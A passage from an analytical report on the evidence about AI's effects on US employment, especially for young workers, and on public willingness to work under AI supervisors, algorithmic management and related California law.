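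Another objection is that the decline began too early for AI chatbots to have caused it. Frank and colleagues (2026) documented this early worsening in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study by Iscenko and Millet in which job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but the drop began in 2022 before ChatGPT's release that November. Interest rates rose in spring 2022, and higher rates can make firms hire less.

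Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect overall employment but poorly explain the especially large fall in entry-level hiring. Their August paper, which covers a longer period, finds that exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30. The pandemic gain was gone by November 2022. The other 17 points of the loss came afterwards, and the gap kept growing even after interest rates began to fall.

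This answers the objection about interest rates well, but it is a weaker answer to one about schooling. People aged 22 to 25 in mid-2026 were about 16 to 19 when the pandemic closed schools. If employers found these graduates less well prepared, the gap would also have widened as more of them entered the job market. But that explanation doesn't predict a difference between jobs that people hand over to AI and jobs in which they work with it, so it is probably incomplete.

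The biggest problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the ADP records but 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and the true gap in that survey could easily be zero. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average firm, and some young people may have found work at small or new firms instead.

Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration. In the Census survey, young people's employment in those sectors grew faster in exposed occupations. In professional services, information and finance, the gap is 23 points at ADP's clients and 21 in the Census survey. A 2024 change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey also accounts for part of the difference. Without weights, the national gap is about 5 points.

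Studies using the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the unemployment rate, have also found little evidence of job losses from AI. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment rose less in occupations more exposed to AI, according to Brookings. But the survey's sample is too small to show much about 22-to-25-year-olds in particular occupations. Government records that cover far more workers show a pattern by age and industry similar to ADP's.

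Young people have probably lost ground in exposed office jobs, and AI is a plausible cause of part of that loss. The 19% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole country. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they can't yet say definitively whether AI is causing the changes.

### The mix of occupations

In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab reason that if AI were automating jobs at scale, a smaller share of people would work in the occupations most at risk. They measure how quickly the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation, has changed since ChatGPT came out. For example, if clerks fell from 10% of workers to 7% and nurses rose from 10% to 13%, the mix would have changed by 3 percentage points.

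The mix of occupations has been changing a little faster than in the past, but the acceleration began before AI was widely used, according to the key points of the lab's first report in beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025). The report found no relationship between exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. A later report again found mostly stability, according to Fortune (2026). More recently, Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reported similar results, with no spike in how long people from highly exposed occupations stay unemployed.

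This measure is too coarse to detect the losses in the ADP records. An 11% fall in jobs held by 4.2% of workers would change the national mix by less than half a percentage point. If a firm hired experienced programmers instead of junior ones, the mix wouldn't change.

But the Yale researchers were testing for mass displacement, and a coarse measure is good enough for that. If AI had eliminated even a tenth of all office jobs without creating similar ones, the mix of jobs would have changed by several percentage points. The Yale and ADP results don't conflict, because neither team found widespread job losses, and only the ADP records are detailed enough to reveal a problem among young workers.

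### Danish workplaces with and without AI

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether anyone uses it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers in Denmark about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to government records of their pay and hours. Their late-2024 survey covered about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations including software development, accounting and teaching.

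Researchers compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT came out. Users earned more even before its release. Afterward, the two groups' earnings and hours changed by the same amount, and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use also employed people for as many hours as would be expected without it.

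The best evidence against blaming AI for young people's difficulties comes from Denmark. Early-career employment fell there too in several exposed occupations, but the fall was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Young workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from roughly 8%. On the most pessimistic reading of the estimates, workplaces that encouraged chatbots account for only about 0.14 points of that fall, or just under a quarter.

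The comparison would miss an effect that hit both kinds of workplace equally. A firm might stop hiring juniors because its managers expect AI to do the work soon, even if it hasn't bought any AI tools. Many workers also used chatbots without encouragement. At workplaces with no policy, tools or training, 41% of workers had tried one at work, compared with 76% where the employer only encouraged it.

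Humlum and Vestergaard found that the 11 occupations kept a stable 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, which would be unlikely if AI had hurt users and non-users alike. They also found no effect at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, offered training and provided company chatbots, where 93% of workers had used a chatbot. However, neither result rules out a hiring freeze that affected only young people, and they list freezes made in anticipation of AI among the possible causes of the decline.

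The study's records end in December 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot and few could give it a whole day's work. It is therefore strong evidence about the first two years of generative AI, but weaker evidence about 2026. Its most useful finding for later years may be that about 85% of users spent some of the time they saved on other tasks, which helps explain how a tool can save labor without reducing employment.

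Freelancers have less protection, because a client can stop ordering work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. In another study, demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%. Payroll records of full-time employees don't include these freelancers.

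### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, 71% more than in October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 28% of the cuts to AI and a third to market and economic conditions (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

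Employers attributed 20,992 announced job cuts to AI in November 2026, more than 16 times October's number, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 160% more than in the same months of 2025, even though total announced cuts fell by 41% to 692,510. The cuts attributed to AI were 21% of that total.

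These numbers are small for a country with 164 million workers. The AI total for the year is about one job in every 1,150, and it includes jobs that still exist. In November, the household-products maker Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The company is based in Ohio, which had far more announced cuts than any other state that month, so this plan may account for much of the sudden rise.

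Employers may not be honest about why they cut jobs. A company that overhired or lost customers can impress investors by saying that AI now does the work, which critics call "AI washing". Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and the labor-data company Lightcast want layoff plans to specify the work that AI changes. This test is sensible because a company that can't say which tasks AI has taken over probably has another reason for the cuts.

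Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, sees a change in which employers cite AI. In November, consumer-goods makers and insurers did so as well as technology companies, and they linked the cuts to long-term plans for how people will work. This makes AI a more believable explanation but doesn't prove that it caused the cuts. Employers can also understate AI's role. Amazon attributed large cuts to reducing bureaucracy while it was investing heavily in AI, according to Fortune, and a company that quietly leaves vacancies unfilled announces no cuts. The count is therefore best treated as a record of what employers say. It could be too high or too low, by an unknown amount, as a measure of the jobs lost to AI.

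### Jobs that workers say they lost or gained

Workers can report losses that employers never announce. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed adults conducted from 30 July to 4 August, 3% said they had lost a job because of AI, 6% said they had gained one, and 9% said they had been promoted (Dixon, 2026). On the face of it, AI has helped more workers than it has hurt.

But the survey covered only people with a job, so it left out anyone who had lost a job to AI and hadn't found another, while including nearly everyone who had gained one. For example, in a labor force of 1,000 with 4% unemployment, 960 people would have a job. About 29 of them would say they lost an earlier job to AI, and 58 would say they gained one. If 10 of the 40 unemployed people had also lost their job to AI, the number who lost a job to AI would rise from 29 to 39.

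That is a third more, but still fewer than the 58 who gained. For the two groups to be equal, AI would have to be responsible for almost three-quarters of current unemployment, which is hard to believe. But the survey also left out people who have stopped looking for work, and it couldn't have counted those who never got a first job. A graduate whose application fails usually doesn't know whether the employer had planned to hire someone before it bought an AI tool. If the ADP study is right that the main effect is less hiring, asking people about lost jobs will miss most of it.

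The percentages are also too small to take literally. Three percent of all US workers is nearly 5 million people, about 23 times the 214,218 job cuts employers have attributed to AI since 2023. Employers surely don't announce every cut, but a gap that wide suggests some respondents were guessing or clicking carelessly. Gallup also found that hardly any laid-off workers blamed AI. Careless answers could inflate the 6% and 9% just as easily, so the survey is weak evidence that AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed.

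### The present and the forecast

All of this evidence is about the past, while Quinnipiac asked about AI's likely effects. Someone could accept every number above and still expect large job losses in the 2030s. A 19% shortfall among one group of young workers also doesn't prove that the country will end up with fewer jobs.

Past records are an especially poor guide when the technology is changing quickly. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software-related tasks. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder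 set of tasks.

The Danish records end before the first of those dates. The ADP records end in June 2026, and at METR's rate the length of the tasks AI can complete has more than doubled since then. Employers also need time to buy new tools, learn to use them and reorganize work around them, so even the latest employment figures partly reflect what older models could do.

Employment won't necessarily fall as quickly as AI improves. METR's tasks have answers that are easy to check, while many jobs involve persuading people, taking responsibility or working with one's hands. A model that succeeds half the time may need someone to check everything it does. Cheaper work can also increase demand, as when companies order more software because it costs less. Rapid progress is a good reason not to treat steady employment figures as reassurance about the next ten years, but we can't use it to predict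 how many jobs there will be.

### Results that would count for or against the 70%

Whether the records support people's expectations depends on what they meant by "job opportunities". If they meant openings for people starting out, the ADP records give them some support. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 2% at the firms covered, while employment of every older group grew. The youngest adults were also the most pessimistic in Quinnipiac's poll. If they meant the total number of jobs, the records so far are slight evidence against them, or at least against anyone who expected the fall to have begun by now.

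If the employment gap spread from people in their early twenties to experienced workers, that would be evidence that the total number of jobs was falling, especially if firms started dismissing people as well as hiring fewer. The evidence would be stronger if firms that adopted AI cut more jobs than similar firms that hadn't. Repeating the Danish study with records from 2025 and 2026 could test this. A fall in the share of 25-to-54-year-olds in work, outside a recession, would be more convincing than either. That age range leaves out most students and retired people, so aging wouldn't explain much of the fall.

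The expectation of fewer jobs would look weaker if the gap among young workers closed while AI kept improving, or if people who couldn't get jobs exposed to AI found others just as easily. Something like the second is already partly happening. At ADP's client firms, losses in exposed occupations lowered total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds by about 6 points, and growth in other occupations offset about 4 of those points. These figures don't measure whether the other jobs pay as well.

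Job growth alone wouldn't show whether AI had reduced employment, because employment might have grown faster without it. If employment rises by 5% over a decade but would have risen by 8% without AI, there are fewer jobs than there would have been, even though the total grew. Quinnipiac's question doesn't make clear whether people should compare future employment with today's level or with what it would be without AI. The question also had no deadline, so no employment report can prove the 70% wrong. Gallup asked about the next 10 years, so its respondents' predictions can be checked against employment records in 2036.

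## Would people work for an AI supervisor, and do some already?

In the March poll, 15% of American adults said they would be willing to work under an AI supervisor, and 80% said they would not. The margin of error for the 15% is about 2.4 points, so the true share is probably between 13% and 17%.

The question described a direct supervisor that assigns tasks and sets schedules, but not whether it could fire workers or whether they could appeal to a human. Respondents who pictured a scheduling app were in effect answering a different question from those who pictured a machine that could fire them.

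The missing details probably made people less willing. Earlier in the interview, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to imagine an AI tool proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Only 3% wanted to rely on the AI alone and 14% on a human alone, while 81% wanted both. The supervisor question offered no such combination. People who would accept a program alongside a human manager had to choose between "willing" and "unwilling", and many presumably chose "unwilling".

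### Who is more willing

| Group | Willing | Unwilling | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 15% | 80% | 5% |
| Gen Z | 18% | 82% | 1% |
| Millennials | 19% | 76% | 5% |
| Gen X | 12% | 83% | 5% |
| Baby Boomers | 13% | 80% | 7% |
| Silent Generation | 7% | 78% | 15% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 11% | 84% | 5% |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 12% | 85% | 3% |
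| Over $200,000 | 13% | 85% | 1% |
| White-collar workers | 11% | 88% | 1% |
| Blue-collar workers | 16% | 81% | 3% |
| Men | 15% | 80% | 5% |
| Women | 14% | 81% | 5% |
| Republicans | 16% | 78% | 6% |
| Democrats | 12% | 84% | 4% |

The difference by income is the least likely to be due to chance. People in households with less than $50,000 a year were about 8 percentage points more likely to be willing to work for an AI supervisor than people who reported higher incomes. The pollsters didn't publish the size of each income group, but if about a third of respondents were in the lowest one, the margin of error for that gap is 5 or 6 points. Poorer people may be more willing because they are less able to turn down work, or because their human bosses have treated them worse, but we can't tell from the poll.

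The 5-point gap between blue-collar and white-collar workers could easily be chance, because the margin of error is about 7 points. The 3-point gap between Gen Z and all adults could easily be chance too. Gen Z and millennials together were about 6 points more willing than the three older generations, which is only slightly more than the margin of error for that comparison. Gen Z was also a little more unwilling than average, since almost all of them gave an answer.

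Women were much more worried than men that AI would make their jobs obsolete, but men and women were almost equally willing to have an AI supervisor. Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation about jobs but, if anything, more open than average to an AI supervisor. Disliking the idea of an AI supervisor therefore seems to be separate from fearing that AI will take jobs.

### Reports that acceptance is growing

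One poll can't show a trend, but some news reports presented the 15% as a sign of growing acceptance. They include TechRadar's *More and more workers say they'd be happy with an AI boss* and ARY News' *AI Manager Role Accepted by 15 Percent of Americans in New Poll* (2026), which says that Americans are "increasingly" saying yes. Quinnipiac University's comparison of the March answers with earlier ones doesn't include the supervisor question, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 15%. TechRadar also describes the 15% as a share of workers, although interviewers asked all adults, including retired people.

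The nearest earlier question is from April 2025, when the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 30% of adults were comfortable with companies using AI to screen job applications and 64% were not. The difference between that 30% and the 15% willing to work for an AI supervisor doesn't show that acceptance fell, because a supervisor affects someone every working day, while a program that screens applications affects them for a few days.

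The pollsters would have to ask the same question again to show that acceptance of AI supervisors has grown. With two samples of about 1,400 people, the margin of error for a change from 15% is a little over 3 points, so the second poll would need to find about 19% for us to be fairly confident of a rise.

### What other surveys find

Surveys by companies that sell workplace products tend to find more support. Resume Now, a website that helps people write résumés, found that 34% of workers would prefer to report to an AI manager and 62% to a human, according to HR Dive. This is hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's result, because anyone who prefers an AI manager should also be willing to have one, yet the share who preferred one is more than twice the share Quinnipiac found willing. The two surveys must have reached different kinds of people or described the idea very differently. Resume Now's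 respondents were unusually keen on AI in general, with 73% supporting its use in decisions about hiring, firing and budgets.

Workday, which sells personnel software, surveyed 3,000 business leaders. ASIS International's *You’re Not My Real Boss! Workers Balk at AI Agent Managers* reports that 75% were comfortable working alongside AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), but only 30% were comfortable taking orders from one. Although the headline refers to workers, the respondents were leaders, who usually give more orders than they take, so their answers are a poor guide to what their employees would accept.

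The headline of Cawley (2026) is more favorable: *A third of workers believe having an AI boss would make them more productive*. Workers could believe this and still not want an AI boss. They might expect to get more done because they would be watched constantly, and turn down the job for the same reason.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on a larger survey of 5,154 adults, conducted from 5 July to 1 August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring without human supervision, and another 34% would let it assist. Between 34% and 44% therefore accept some role for AI in hiring, but most of them want a human to make the final decision. The online sample was not random, so the exact percentages may be off. The gap between the two answers is less of a concern because both come from the same people.

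| Survey | Who answered | What they accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers University | US adults | AI making final hiring decisions without human supervision | Under 10% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | US adults | A job with an AI program as direct supervisor | 15% |
| Workday (ASIS International) | Business leaders | Taking orders from an AI agent | 30% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025 | US adults | Companies using AI to screen job applications | 30% |
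| Rutgers University | US adults | AI assisting with hiring decisions | 34% |
| Resume Now (HR Dive) | Workers | An AI manager in preference to a human one | 34% |

### Experiments with human and AI managers

People may object to software doing some parts of a manager's job more than others. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Lee (2018) had people read about decisions at work that either a manager or an algorithm had made. They thought the algorithm was as fair as the manager when it assigned or scheduled work, but less fair when it hired people or evaluated their work, and they trusted it less with those decisions.

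Quinnipiac's question mentioned just these two duties, assigning tasks and setting schedules, yet 80% said no. Perhaps the words "direct supervisor" also made people think of being judged. And accepting one scheduling decision is a much smaller step than accepting a whole job.

*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) offers an explanation for why people dislike being judged by software. People thought personnel decisions were less fair when an algorithm made them, because they felt it reduced a person to numbers and ignored their circumstances. A salesperson whose figures fell during a family illness might expect a human to take the illness into account.

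Employees whose work is evaluated by an AI can be more positive. *Perceived Fairness of Human Managers Compared with Artificial Intelligence* (Qin, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment in which employees considered AI fairer and more accurate than the average human manager. But these were structured evaluations based on a lot of data, which suit software well. Employees were also comparing AI with an average manager, and some have a much better one.

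Knowing that AI is involved can change how people work. Tong and colleagues tested this in a 2021 field experiment on performance feedback, *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*. Using AI to produce the feedback created value for the company, but telling employees that it came from AI offset that value. The negative effect of telling them was smaller among those who had been at the company longer, so the researchers suggest giving AI feedback to them and human feedback to newcomers.

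That gives employers a reason to keep quiet about AI, but in the Rutgers University survey, 76% of respondents said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

### A factory in Minecraft

Many experiments only pretend to have an AI manager. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), for example, participants were told that an AI manager would pick the best player for a bonus, but the choice was random. Such experiments can show how people feel about the idea of an AI manager, but not how a real one would affect their pay.

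In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) used programs that actually evaluated people. They built a workplace in the video game Minecraft and recruited 382 players as workers. Each worker had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe, which requires finding materials and crafting simpler tools first. A manager watched and then rated the worker as beginner (paid nothing), intermediate (paid 20 cents) or advanced (paid 50 cents).

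The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of four kinds of manager. The first was a skilled human player, and the second was a human who received a recommendation from an AI. The third was that AI on its own, which followed rules based on how quickly a worker progressed toward the pickaxe. The fourth was a different AI trained on ratings by people who had watched videos of the game. Neither AI was a language model.

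| Who gave the rating | Beginner (0¢) | Intermediate (20¢) | Advanced (50¢) | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29¢ |
| Human advised by the rule-based AI | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26¢ |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18¢ |
| AI trained on viewers' ratings | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11¢ |
| Workers, rating themselves beforehand | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28¢ (implied) |

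Human managers paid workers about what the workers' ratings of themselves would imply. The rule-based AI paid about 40% less, but workers thought it was just as fair, and the researchers found no clear drop in motivation. Workers felt unfairly treated when a human manager rated them lower than they rated themselves, but this gap affected their sense of fairness much less under the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues think people take a low rating from a machine less personally, and warn that employers could use this to cut pay without protest.

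Another possible reason is that the rule-based AI called fewer people beginners than the human managers did. Only 11% of its ratings paid nothing, compared with 23% of the humans' ratings. The AI also almost never called anyone advanced, but workers may mind getting zero much more than missing the top rate, especially when, as in this experiment, they can't compare ratings with each other.

The second AI fits that explanation too. Nearly half of its ratings paid nothing, and workers under it thought they were treated less fairly and became less motivated. Motivation fell by an estimated 0.07 on the researchers' scale under the rule-based AI and 0.14 under the second, but the difference is uncertain because the ranges around those estimates overlap a great deal. The title's "without demotivation" is therefore a little too strong.

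The experiment lasted about 40 minutes, and the workers were mostly young men who play Minecraft. Losing 40% of a salary would be much harder for a parent to accept than losing 11 cents a round is for a player, whether a person or an AI made the decision.

### Language models as managers

There is less evidence about managers that are language models, which are probably the kind of AI most respondents had in mind. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) put people and 21 language models in the role of a manager assigning tasks to either a human or an AI worker. The manager learned how accurate each worker was likely to be and how much the human would enjoy the task. Sometimes the AI worker was better at a task the human would have enjoyed, so the manager had to give up either accuracy or enjoyment. This choice matters to anyone considering a job under an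 AI supervisor, because one that assigns tasks only by accuracy could leave people with whatever the software does badly.

### Why people might accept what they say they would refuse

A real job offer includes a wage. Someone who would refuse an AI supervisor at equal pay might accept one for two dollars more an hour, and an unemployed person might accept one for no extra pay. A survey could measure this by offering people pairs of jobs that vary randomly in pay, hours and type of supervisor. Their choices would show how much extra pay people would need to accept an AI supervisor, which would be more useful to know than the share who say they are willing.

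Many workers would also never be asked whether they accept an AI supervisor. An employer can introduce software that plans shifts, then let it assign tasks, and later let it rate performance. At each step, an employee who objects has to accept the change or look for another job, and most people don't resign over a new scheduling system. Something similar has already happened with AI tools. In the Rutgers University survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required them to use AI.

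People may also dislike the idea of an AI manager more than they would dislike having one. Dong and colleagues make this point about studies in which people respond to imagined AI, and the employees in Qin's field experiment liked AI evaluation once they had it. But some of the 15% may have made the opposite error, picturing a boss without moods or favorites, and would be unhappy to find that they couldn't explain to it why they were late.

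Employers don't need most people to be willing to work for an AI supervisor, at least at first. If 15% of the country's 164 million workers would accept one, that is about 25 million people, probably far more than the number of such jobs. The 80% who are reluctant would start to matter only when employers ran out of willing applicants or imposed AI supervisors on existing staff.

### Software that already directs work

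Many people already take instructions from software. In algorithmic management, software assigns, schedules, monitors or evaluates work that a human manager would otherwise direct. It doesn't have to involve AI in the modern sense, and some of it is older than ChatGPT.

In a large warehouse, software often splits customers' orders into single items and sends them one at a time, with their shelf locations, to a worker's handheld scanner. The worker walks to the shelf and scans the item, and the scanner displays the next one. Because the system records the time of every scan, it can calculate how many items a person picks per hour and how long they pause. It compares these figures with a target and flags people who fall short.

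A human manager then usually has to find out why the worker was slow. A shelf may have been empty or a machine may have jammed, and the scanner doesn't record that. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers, calls managers "context probers" for this reason. Workers felt that a manager could soften the software's effect by looking into the circumstances, or make it worse by going strictly by the numbers.

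Ride-hailing has less human management. When a passenger requests a trip, the app offers it to a nearby driver, who has a few seconds to accept. The app also sets the fare and suggests the route. Afterward the passenger rates the driver, and a driver whose rating falls too low can lose access to the app. Dong and colleagues cite research in which ride-hailing and delivery workers drove longer hours for lower earnings under this kind of management.

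Neither job quite matches the one in Quinnipiac's question. The ride-hailing app assigns work to drivers without a human supervisor in between, but drivers choose their own hours. The warehouse software assigns tasks, and similar software may set the shifts, but the worker still has a human boss. A ride-hailing app can also end a person's work altogether, which the question didn't mention.

AI can shape people's work without supervising them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment by Jia and colleagues (2024) in which a chatbot contacted customers first and decided which ones 40 human sales agents would speak to, passing on those who were interested. The skilled agents sold more and were happier because they no longer had to make the dull calls. The less skilled agents were left with harder conversations and reported stress and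 lower morale.

Customer support agents in another study from the review had more freedom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) studied 5,179 agents, some of whom had an AI that suggested replies during conversations. Agents with the AI could ignore it, which a worker usually can't do with a supervisor, and only about 38% of their messages were based on its suggestions.

### How common it is

Software that does part of a manager's job is common, especially in the United States. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports on an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries. About 90% of the American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

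The 90% is the share of firms that use at least one such tool. A company that uses software to record working hours and leaves the rest to human managers could be counted alongside one whose software assigns every task. Many of the 80% who rejected an AI supervisor probably already work for employers that have automated some part of supervision, but the figure doesn't mean that 90% of Americans work for a program.

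Newer AI can take over more of the coordination between people. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) studied workplaces where AI gave employees assignments or recommendations they were expected to follow. Workers said the AI was presumed to be right, so following it was much easier than going against it. They also had fewer reasons to talk to their managers and colleagues, who used to answer their questions, agree to exceptions and teach them things.

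Managers in that study tended to see a worker who ignored the AI as disrupting everyone else's work, while workers mostly judged its instructions by their own immediate tasks. Workers needed a way to challenge patterns in the AI's decisions, rather than single decisions. If a program gives someone the worst shift five weeks in a row, no single shift is worth a complaint and each may have a sensible explanation, but the pattern could be unfair. A worker who sees only one week's schedule can't easily prove it.

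These workplaces are closer to the one in Quinnipiac's question, but they still had human managers with views about whether workers should comply. This is a weaker form of AI supervision than having a program as the direct supervisor, though it may be the form most people encounter first.

### What the law says

US law on automated management is patchy. California's AB 701 has regulated warehouse quotas since January 2022. Large warehouse employers must tell workers their quotas in writing, and can't punish them for missing a quota that they didn't know about or that left no time for meal and rest breaks. The law applies whether a person or a program sets the quota, but it doesn't stop employers from letting software assign the work.

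A broader California bill, SB 7, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have barred employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. It would also have required them to tell workers when they were using such systems. The legislature passed it in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. The bill would not have banned AI supervisors of the kind Quinnipiac described, since a program could still have assigned tasks and set schedules.

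Some workers want a protected right to ask for a human instead of an AI agent, which neither measure included. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), researchers asked workers and managers about agents that would stand in for a particular manager, for instance in meetings. Participants liked handing over administrative chores, but one said that workers would "hate it deeply" if an agent constantly gave them orders. Participants proposed the right to a human because many employees don't feel able to refuse an agent. They also pointed out that a manager might gladly hand over a routine conversation that the worker relies on to build trust.
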